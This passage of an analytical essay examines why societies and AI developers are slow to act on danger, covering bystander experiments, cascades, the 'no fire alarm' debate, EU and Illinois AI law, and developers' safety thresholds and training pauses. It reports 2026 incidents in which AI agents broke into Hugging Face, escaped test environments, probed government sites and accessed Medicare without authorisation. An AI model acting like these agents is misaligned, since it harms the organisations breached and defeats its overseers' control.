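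In Pindyck's own example, it would cost $2 billion to stop emitting a pollutant, and each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. His formula implies that without uncertainty the policy would be worthwhile once the damage reached $16. Because future damage is uncertain and the cost can't be recovered, he finds that society should wait until the damage reaches $32. This assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If none of it ever disappeared, the threshold would fall to about $21. Permanent damage therefore strengthens the case for acting early, but not quite enough to justify acting at $20.

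The $32 threshold depends partly on Pindyck's assumption that the policy is all or nothing. When he lets governments cut emissions in stages, they may make a large first cut and tighten the limits later if damage rises. His model also assumes that uncertainty never ends and that damage changes gradually, so it is of little use for judging sudden catastrophes.

Expecting to learn faster can even be a reason to be more cautious now. Pindyck describes a 1992 model by Charles Kolstad in which pollution is permanent but the cost of controls is recoverable. The faster people expect to learn, the less they should pollute at first, because they can relax the controls later but can't remove the pollution.

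### The dispute over AI regulation

In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examined whether slowing down a promising technology could ever make economic sense. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, AI raises growth but may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't stop using it. They suggest, for example, that secondary schools might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

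Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt AI slowly at first and faster once it is more confident, because it learns about the risks as time passes without a disaster. Firms adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of any damage. A social media company, for instance, may profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Ideally, a government would tax AI differently in each industry. If it can't, it may do better to ban AI temporarily where the potential harm is greatest.

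Faster progress in AI can justify slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage AI could do grows with its capabilities, so a faster-growing technology is also more dangerous if it goes wrong. When the future gains are enormous, a short delay also loses little of them. The result would not hold for harms that stay the same size as AI improves.

In their model, people become less worried only slowly as time passes without a disaster. Suppose people put the chance of an eventual disaster at 30%, and a disaster that is coming takes ten years on average to arrive. After seven years without one, they would still put the chance at about 18%. A capability that doubles every four months would double about 21 times in that time.

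*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) objects to the assumption that society learns simply by waiting. If harms show up only when people use AI, delaying adoption also delays the evidence. In Gans's two-period model, a regulator who allows wider use is more likely to discover any harm.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and would do damage of 4 if harmful, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. A regulator who ignored learning would allow AI if the chance of harm was below 25%. If the regulator takes learning into account and can withdraw AI after discovering harm, full adoption is worthwhile up to about a 39% chance of harm. (This figure follows from the payoff formula in Gans's draft; the threshold printed there has a sign error and would give 61%.) If AI can't be withdrawn, full adoption is right only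 up to about 15%, and at 25% the regulator should start by adopting halfway.

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less about caution than about how people discover harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before people use AI. Gans's argument is strong for these harms where people can still reverse course. It is weaker for hacking, because testers can measure much of a model's hacking skill before release.

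Regulation can also do damage that is hard to undo. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that product liability might be extended. Dropping such a plan would not quickly recover the inventions lost in the meantime. This supports waiting before passing a broad law that would be hard to amend, especially if the harms it addresses can be repaired.

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so waiting for evidence first keeps more options open. A rule that delays publication for a fixed period is also easier to reverse than publication itself. But researchers and defenders can't use the model during the delay.

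A six-month pause also ends on its own, but a country that pauses alone may not regain its lead, and the pause does little good unless someone uses the time to learn. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans prefers small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. A trial in a few schools could work that way. Such a trial would be much harder with downloadable hacking tools, because a criminal needs only one copy to use them or pass them on.

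## How people in groups wait for each other

People sometimes ignore a danger because they don't want to look foolish in front of others. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, blew smoke into the room through a vent and waited six minutes to see who would report it.

| Who was in the room | How many reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% of 24 people |
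| One participant and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of 10 people |
| Three participants | 38% of 8 groups |

If being in a group had made no difference, at least one person would have reported the smoke in 98% of the three-person groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only 38% of them, which is what we would expect if each person's chance of reporting had dropped from 75% to about 15%. Only one of the 24 people in these groups reported the smoke in the first four minutes.

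The samples were tiny. A result of one person in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, and three groups in eight with a rate anywhere from 9% to 76%. But even the upper limits of 45% and 76% are well below the 75% and 98%, respectively, that we would expect if being with other people made no difference.

Bystanders behave better in other emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings from several countries, which found that bystanders usually step in when a real conflict turns aggressive. It also found that victims are more likely to get help when more people are around. The two results are compatible, because a fight is hard to mistake for anything else, while smoke from a vent could be steam. Someone in a large crowd may also step in even if each person is less likely to help than they would be alone. Concern about AI is more like the smoke, because people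 disagree about what they are seeing.

### Hidden worry and honest imitation

One explanation of the smoke experiment is pluralistic ignorance. A worried person tries to look calm while checking how the others react. The others do the same, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. Latané and Darley thought other people's calm mattered mainly because it changed how participants interpreted the smoke. They put less weight on the fear of embarrassment.

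A group can also ignore a danger even when no one is hiding anything. Suppose people decide one after another whether to prepare for a danger that has a 50% chance of being real. Each person has a private sign that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier people did, but not their signs. When the evidence is evenly balanced, people follow their own sign.

If the first two people do nothing, the third should do nothing either, even if her own sign points to danger. The first two must have had reassuring signs, and two signs against one put the chance of danger at only 30%. Everyone after her is in the same position, so nobody prepares. Economists call this an information cascade. If the danger is real, the chance that the group ends up ignoring it is about 16%, however many people there are. If a hundred people pooled their signs instead, they would almost certainly get it right.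 (The hospitals that watched each other for signs of a cyberattack could also choose when to act, whereas here each person decides in turn.)

A confidential survey could show whether a group is in pluralistic ignorance or an information cascade. In pluralistic ignorance, most people would say that they are worried but that others probably are not, and publishing the result might be enough to change their behaviour. In an information cascade, most people would say that they see little danger and would correctly believe that others agree. Publishing those opinions would tell them nothing new, so they need to see each other's evidence.

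### The argument that AI has no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the smoke experiment in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. His argument has four steps:

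1. People in company hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, although they tell themselves that they are unsure about the danger.
2. A fire alarm gets them to leave because it creates common knowledge: everyone knows that it is time to go, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Nobody then loses face by leaving. The strength of the evidence can't be the reason, because an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door.
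3. Nothing short of AGI itself will create common knowledge that AGI is close, because people will be able to explain away every earlier sign.
4. Anyone who waits for such an event will therefore act too late to help much, or not at all. People should act now, even though they feel uncertain.

In much of the essay, Yudkowsky argues that every sign will be disputable. He points out that even inventors have failed to see their own success coming, and people outside the leading project know even less. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

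Achievements in AI also tend to look less impressive once they happen. Yudkowsky argues that when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess is easier for machines than they had thought.

Yudkowsky also doubts that experts' forecasts of AGI rest on any real model of progress. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When the survey asked instead about automating every occupation, the forecast was 121 years. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

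The Wright and Fermi examples are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when flight really was that far away. The examples show that a confident forecast of a distant date is weak evidence that a technology is far off, but they don't show that AGI is near.

Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who think they are merely uncertain. They should imagine that everyone gives AGI a 50% chance within some number of years and agrees on the right policy at that probability. If they would then support the policy without hesitation, the probability was not what held them back. The test is good at detecting embarrassment. However, someone who expects better evidence soon might still want to wait even if everyone agreed, because keeping a decision open can be valuable.

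### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), who had led the survey of AI researchers, replied to Yudkowsky. She tentatively accepts that people respond less to danger when others are watching, but rejects his account of how alarms work.

People often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang while the smoke came in, and people sitting with actors still stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. When a Woolworths store burned in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, reportedly because diners were reluctant to leave before finishing their meals or paying. Grace is unsure how well supported this explanation is. If alarms sometimes fail, hearing one does not create common knowledge that it is time to leave, because no one can be certain that everyone else thinks so.

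In her view, an alarm is useful because it gives cautious people something to point to besides their own judgement. Someone who gets up to look for a fire seems more reasonable if an alarm is ringing than if they only think they smell smoke. Evidence of this kind can build up gradually, and she thinks there is already plenty of it for AI. One of her examples is a survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as the destruction of the world.

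Grace thinks that societies usually respond to danger as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few people speak up early at the risk of embarrassment. Concern about the ozone hole, nuclear weapons and climate change grew and became acceptable gradually. She therefore expects the fear of looking foolish to slow but not stop the response to AI.

Her evidence about alarms is mostly anecdotal, and the actors in the filmed rerun had been told to stay calm. The evidence is enough to show that alarms do not reliably get people moving, but not to show how often they fail.

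Both writers accept Yudkowsky's claim that people hold back when others are present, and the experiment supports it, at least for ambiguous dangers. His explanation of how fire alarms work is doubtful, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because an event could make concern about AI respectable even if real fire alarms work in some other way.

The claim that every sign will be disputable has held up well so far. Even after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, industry leaders disagreed about whether AI development should slow down.

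But it doesn't follow that people will stay silent. Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI groups to still be publishing articles against such fears when AGI was almost complete. By September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for a way to control the pace of development. Yudkowsky did allow that worry might become respectable very late, so someone who thinks AGI is nearly here could still defend his prediction. So far, the evidence fits Grace's account of a gradual response better.

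Her conclusion is less reassuring when the danger grows exponentially, because it can grow a lot during even a short delay. Warming has also continued through decades of rising concern about climate change, so a society can respond step by step and still be too slow.

### How one person can stop a chain

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a threshold model, in which each person acts once a certain number of others have acted. His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will start alone, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. There are now two rioters, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

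If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a single rioter, so the riot would end there. An onlooker might think that the first crowd was a mob and the second a group of peaceful citizens with one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

In a crowd with more realistic thresholds, a small change can have the same effect. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12. About two people act without any encouragement, a couple more join them, and the chain stops at about four. If the standard deviation is 13 instead, slightly more people have low thresholds, and practically everyone ends up acting. Lowering the average to 24 while keeping the standard deviation at 12 has the same result.

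A gradual build-up of evidence can therefore produce a sudden response. As signs of a danger accumulate, people may become slightly less hesitant every month while the number who speak out hardly changes, until one more small drop in hesitancy leads nearly everyone to speak out. In the model, a false alarm can spread just as easily, because people's thresholds depend on what others do and not on whether those others are right. Everyone in the model can also see everyone else, whereas real people mostly notice friends and colleagues.

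The economist Timur Kuran explained why such shifts surprise even close observers. When an opinion is risky or embarrassing, people hide it, which he called preference falsification. Nobody can then tell how many people secretly agree or how much encouragement they need to say so. A country one protest away from revolution can look as quiet as a country nowhere near one. Kuran applied the idea to the 1989 fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments. In a poll of East Germans a few months later, about three-quarters said the revolution had completely surprised them.

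After the shift, people have a reason to claim that they always supported it, so it looks inevitable in hindsight. Such claims also make the theory hard to test. Hidden preferences could explain almost any sudden change, so good evidence would have to include private opinions recorded before the change.

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

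On the day of publication, there were 1,134 signatories, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Meta AI's chief scientist; and two senior figures at Google DeepMind.

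Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of being able to pace development, while Meta declined to comment. The employees wanted the means to slow AI down if that became necessary, not an immediate slowdown, as the headline implies.

This distinction made the letter easier to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi praises the organisers for choosing "pacing" over "pause" and for leaving out the full extent of the dangers. People could therefore sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down.

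Some signatories had serious doubts. The Decoder reports that the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. His reason resembles arguments from the fire-alarm debate. The statement probably did help, because an employee who worries about the pace of AI research can now point to more than a thousand colleagues who have publicly said the same, including some of the people in charge.

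The letter is weaker evidence that these employees had been hiding their worries. Nobody had asked them in confidence before the letter, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many people refused to sign or were never asked. A letter can also show how many people want something but not how strongly they want it.

### The endorsements of September

On 12 September, Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

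Other powerful people did not join them. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Axios reported that President Trump rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president. At the end of the month, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

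Amodei's essay may have prompted Altman and Musk to speak the same week, but it didn't bring long-hidden opinions into the open, so the endorsements only resemble a threshold cascade. All three had expressed similar concerns long before. Amodei and Altman signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Musk signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Gold reports that Altman had also said in a podcast on the day of the July letter that the industry might have to pace development.

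The July letter does not look like a public cascade either. thezvi counted 1,224 signatories the day after publication, so about 93% of the signatories had signed by the end of the first day. If people had been waiting for others to sign publicly, more would probably have signed later. A cascade could have happened before publication, while the organisers were collecting signatures. Collecting names before publication protects the first signatories, because the public never sees their names alone. To find out whether this mattered, a researcher would need to know the order in which people signed and what each knew about the others.

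Incidents probably explain part of the letter's timing. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in by its agents a week before the letter, and Altman referred to it when he spoke about pacing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* also links the break-in to the letter. But the letter is about automated AI research and does not mention the break-in. The organisers may also have started before the disclosure, since a week is a short time to gather more than a thousand names.

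Incidents involving a company's own models better explain its decisions to make larger sacrifices. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported pausing some of their work after such incidents. Zuckerberg's example of the Muse delay also shows that a company can hold back a model over its own concerns without supporting a general slowdown.

Most of the public statements required little sacrifice. Signing the July letter committed nobody to slowing down, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI took a smaller risk because some of their own leaders had signed too. Letting in outside evaluators is a bigger concession, since they may find something embarrassing, but a company can do so and keep developing at full speed. The signatories may still be sincere, but their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up.

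People have a lower threshold for speaking in favour of pacing than for actually slowing down. By 2026 an AI executive could call for pacing without much risk of looking foolish, but slowing down could still mean losing customers to a competitor. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Suppose that six developers are each willing to slow down only if the other five do, so every threshold is 5. If all six slowed down together, none would have a reason to speed up again, but nobody will go first. Praising the idea changes nothing unless it lowers someone's threshold. If one of the six always refuses, the other five will not slow down either, however much they agree with each other. Suppose instead that two would slow down on their own and three more would follow once those two had. Five of the six would then slow down even without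 the last one.

In the September statements, Amodei and Altman committed themselves to evaluators, but neither said how many competitors would have to slow down before his own company did, so outsiders can't tell whether one agreement would get the companies to slow down or whether Zuckerberg's refusal alone would prevent it.

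## How long companies and governments take to act

Once a company or a government has stopped waiting for others, it still needs time to act. Economists have studied this delay for decades, because a government that wants to soften a recession must first notice that there is one. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Milton Friedman, who divided the delay in economic policy into three lags:

1. The recognition lag runs from the need for action to the moment policymakers see that need.
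2. The decision lag runs from then until they act.
3. The implementation lag runs from the action to its effect.

The recognition lag starts when action is first needed, which may be before anyone could have seen a sign of that need. It can therefore start before the response lag.

Some institutions take longer to act than others. In the United States, a spending bill has to go through committees, pass votes in Congress and get the president's signature. Interest rate decisions are usually quicker because a single committee of the central bank makes them, as Lumen Learning's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal & Monetary Policy* explains.

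In their textbook, Mankiw and Scarth compare economic policymakers to a novice ship's pilot. Because the ship responds slowly, the pilot steers too hard and then overcorrects. A government can make the same mistake if its extra spending arrives after a recession has ended. When a problem grows exponentially, however, a late measure is more likely to be too weak, because the government designed it for the problem as it was months or years earlier.

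### Is law bound to come late?

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is often too embedded in the economy and daily life to control easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because young technologies are still changing, and many of their effects appear only after people have built the technologies into products and used them widely.

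Collingridge thought societies could still have some control over technology if, instead of trying to forecast better, they chose technologies and policies that they could easily correct later. Genus and Stirling found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his ideas.

Late regulation sometimes works well enough. Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* describes a business built from existing hardware and software. Its inventors had probably not foreseen its harms, but regulators later brought it under control. The piece adds that failing to innovate can also be irresponsible, so early regulation has drawbacks too.

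An AI model is hardest to control once its developer has published the weights. Not knowing early on what a model can do is less of a problem for skills that testers can measure before release, such as hacking.

The law professor Gary Marchant makes a broader claim, which he calls the pacing problem. He told ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In his 2011 chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, he argues that law may even be slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked and courts moving very slowly. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules.

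Regulators can have good reasons to wait. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* points out that an innovation may fail, wasting the effort of regulating it, and that premature rules are often too strict or too lax. These reasons justify only the time that regulators spend learning. The Academy also lists less defensible causes of delay, including flaws in the regulatory process and in the regulators themselves.

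Marchant's claim is also hard to test. A law about a specific technology nearly always comes after the technology itself, and nobody counts the inventions that needed no new law because an old one already covered them. Whether a delay matters depends on how long it lasts and how much the technology advances in the meantime.

### Nine doublings of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented case. In October 2020, EU leaders asked the European Commission to define high-risk AI, so they had recognised some need for rules by then. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives most of the later dates. The last column of the table assumes that time horizons double every seven months, which is the trend since 2019.

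| Stage | End of stage | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Commission's proposal (21 April 2021) to political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 31.6 | 4.5 |
| To entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| To the first duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 12 | 1.7 |
| To the power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Total | | 63.4 | about 9 |

Over nine doublings, the length of tasks AI models could complete grew about 500-fold between the proposal and the start of enforcement. This probably understates the growth, because time horizons have doubled faster in recent years. If they doubled every four months, they would have grown 64-fold in the last two years, compared with 11-fold if they doubled every seven months.

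However, the rules on general-purpose models took less than the full five years: 44 months from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, or just over six doublings. The Commission's proposal, published 19 months before the launch, had no specific rules for such models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. A faster legislature might have passed a law that missed the most important AI products of the decade, which supports the Academy's case for waiting. But this applies only to the time before the agreement in December 2023. The EU then needed another 32 months to put the agreed rules into effect.

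For the final 12 of those months, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. It gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only in August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). It can now also demand access to models for testing, and its fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

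Regulators need enough staff to use their powers. The EU AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even so, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

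The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. The rules were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement largely to delays in writing the technical standards and guidance that companies need in order to comply. A code of practice for general-purpose models also came out more than two months late, in July 2025. Several countries had still not named national supervisors a year after the deadline.

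If firms adopt AI slowly, the EU's delay of its rules for high-risk AI systems does less harm than the length of the delay suggests, because those rules govern how organisations use AI. The rules for general-purpose models address dangers that can arrive much sooner, and the EU did not postpone its power to enforce those rules.

The EU can also legislate quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the amendment containing the postponement took only about nine months from proposal to law. Legislators added to it a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment.

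On the day the EU's ban on apps that generate non-consensual nudes began, the Commission also sent Google, Apple and Meta questions about such apps under an older law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban was much simpler than the rest of the AI Act because hardly anyone defends these apps and enforcing it requires fewer technical standards. A deadline also helped, since legislators wanted to postpone the Act's high-risk rules before they took effect in August.

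### Illinois and Washington

Illinois lawmakers decided quickly but allowed a long time for implementation. Their law, SB 315, is the first in the United States to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. The bill reached the state senate in January 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement* shows that the original version made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans. Counting from that date would wrongly suggest that lawmakers deliberated about AI for 17 months.

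In May 2026, Illinois senators replaced the entire text of the bill and passed it on the 21st. The General Assembly gave final approval eight days later, and the governor signed the law on 6 July. Illinois moved fast partly because California and New York had already done much of the work of recognising the problem and drafting a response, and it could model its text on their laws.

Illinois's AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The first audits will come almost 18 months after the law was signed. A capability that doubles every four months would double about four and a half times in that period, growing 22-fold. Developers will use some of the time to build compliance programmes, and auditors have to learn how to check an AI company, so an audit next month might be of little use.

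There is no comparable federal law. In November, the lawyer Tam noted in *United States* that several proposals had bipartisan support but none had passed. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but the White House remained Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the timing of any law uncertain for that reason.

A voluntary agreement was quicker. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to a White House statement after a meeting on 3 December, the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, about four months after signing. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

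That is less than a quarter of the time Illinois allows, but hiring an auditor is not the same as completing an audit. The accord also has no legal force, and companies can promise to act faster when they face no legal consequences for breaking the promise.

Some lawmakers want to prepare for AI emergencies. In November, members of the House founded a caucus that is meant to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The caucus plans to assess the causes of an incident and inform Congress. This could shorten the time it takes to recognize a problem, but a caucus cannot order a company to do anything. The same month, California's governor proposed AI safety legislation that includes ways for the state to respond to emergencies, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With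 Framework*.

### How long incidents stay hidden

Before anyone can respond to an incident, somebody has to discover it, and before outsiders can respond, somebody has to tell them. Three cases from 2026 show how much these delays vary:

| Incident | When it happened | When someone discovered it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | by 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI finds its agents likely responsible) | 16 July (the break-in); later in July (OpenAI's role) |
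| AI access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June | August | September |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | from April | not public | 30 July |

Hugging Face made the attack on it public within days, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to establish that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Medicare access went undiscovered for about two months and became public about a month later. At a doubling time of four months, those three months are about three-quarters of a doubling.

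Illinois's new law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). In a case like Medicare's, such a deadline could have removed much of the month between discovery and disclosure, at least for the authorities, but not the two months before anyone discovered the problem.

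Companies find more incidents when they look for them. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed what its models had been doing. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of these organisations might never have known without the review.

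Officials act slowly even after a well-publicised incident. In October, nearly three months after the Hugging Face break-in, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January.

One obstacle is a dispute about whether the AI Act covers models still in testing, as the agents in these incidents were. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This is a small example of the problem of obsolete rules that Marchant describes, because legislators were thinking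 mainly about products that companies choose to sell, and the incidents happened before any sale.

### Deciding in advance

Governments avoid some delays in economic policy by deciding beforehand what to do. When people lose their jobs in a recession, spending on unemployment benefits rises without a new vote, because the law already defines who qualifies. Economists call this an automatic stabiliser. It is an advance commitment, meaning a rule set beforehand that a stated measurement will trigger a stated action.

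AI developers have similar rules in their safety policies. A typical rule names a dangerous capability, a level at which it becomes serious, and the safeguards the company must have at that level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, because it could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

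The trigger has to lie well below the level of real danger, because the capability keeps growing until the safeguards work. If growth is exponential, then in the worst case

trigger level = danger level × 2^(−(test interval + decision lag + implementation lag) / doubling time)

The test interval is included because a model may cross the trigger just after a test. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months, needs six months to build the safeguards, and works on a capability that doubles every four months:

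| Decision lag | Total delay | Latest safe trigger, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 21% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 12.5% |
| 9 months | 18 months | 4.4% |

A company that decides in advance how to respond can wait until the capability reaches a fifth of the dangerous level. A company that would need nine months to decide has to start at less than a twentieth of that level, when the evidence is much weaker and more of its alarms will be false. Advance commitments can therefore appeal to people who dislike acting too early as well as to people who fear acting too late.

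A commitment removes the decision lag only if the company keeps it. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but dropped that pledge in a new version of its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

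This condition is reasonable in that, if one developer stops and its rivals carry on, the danger may be much the same and a less careful company may take the lead. But it also means that the promise lapses in a close race, when the pressure to skip safeguards is greatest. Anthropic could also make this change alone. A pledge that a company can rewrite by itself may save time on ordinary decisions, but it is least reliable when it is hardest to keep.

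OpenAI's policy restricted its work in 2026. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, which is close to what the policy promises. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began a restricted release two days later. Crossing the policy's highest threshold therefore limited how people could use Astra but did not prevent its release.

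Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can also require judgement, and the developer usually makes that decision. The audits in Illinois will let outsiders check whether developers comply with the law, but will not by themselves show that a company has set its thresholds in the right place.

### Pausing after an incident

OpenAI paused training twice in response to incidents. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after a model escaped its test environment. That pause lasted two weeks, though OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

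The second pause followed another incident on 20 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it was the second in three months. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. These dates mean the pause began on the day of the incident, so OpenAI decided within hours. The European Commission took months just to decide whether to open a case, but it had to establish that a law applied, which OpenAI did not have to do.

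An 11-day pause does little to slow the growth of capabilities. At a doubling time of four months, it would have held back growth of about 6% even if it had delayed all of OpenAI's progress. The pause was valuable for the time it gave the company, which says it found and repaired weaknesses in its systems before it restarted.

Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. They did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses the day before, and had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the ones affecting its main safeguards.

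Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice than either pause, because OpenAI could not earn revenue from a model it kept back. The three cases show that a developer can stop quickly without a government order. They are weaker evidence that one would do so again, because each company was dealing with an embarrassing problem in its own models and also had commercial reasons to fix it. Nobody yet knows how long a developer would stop for a danger that had not already appeared, or that mainly threatened other people.

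### What a false alarm costs

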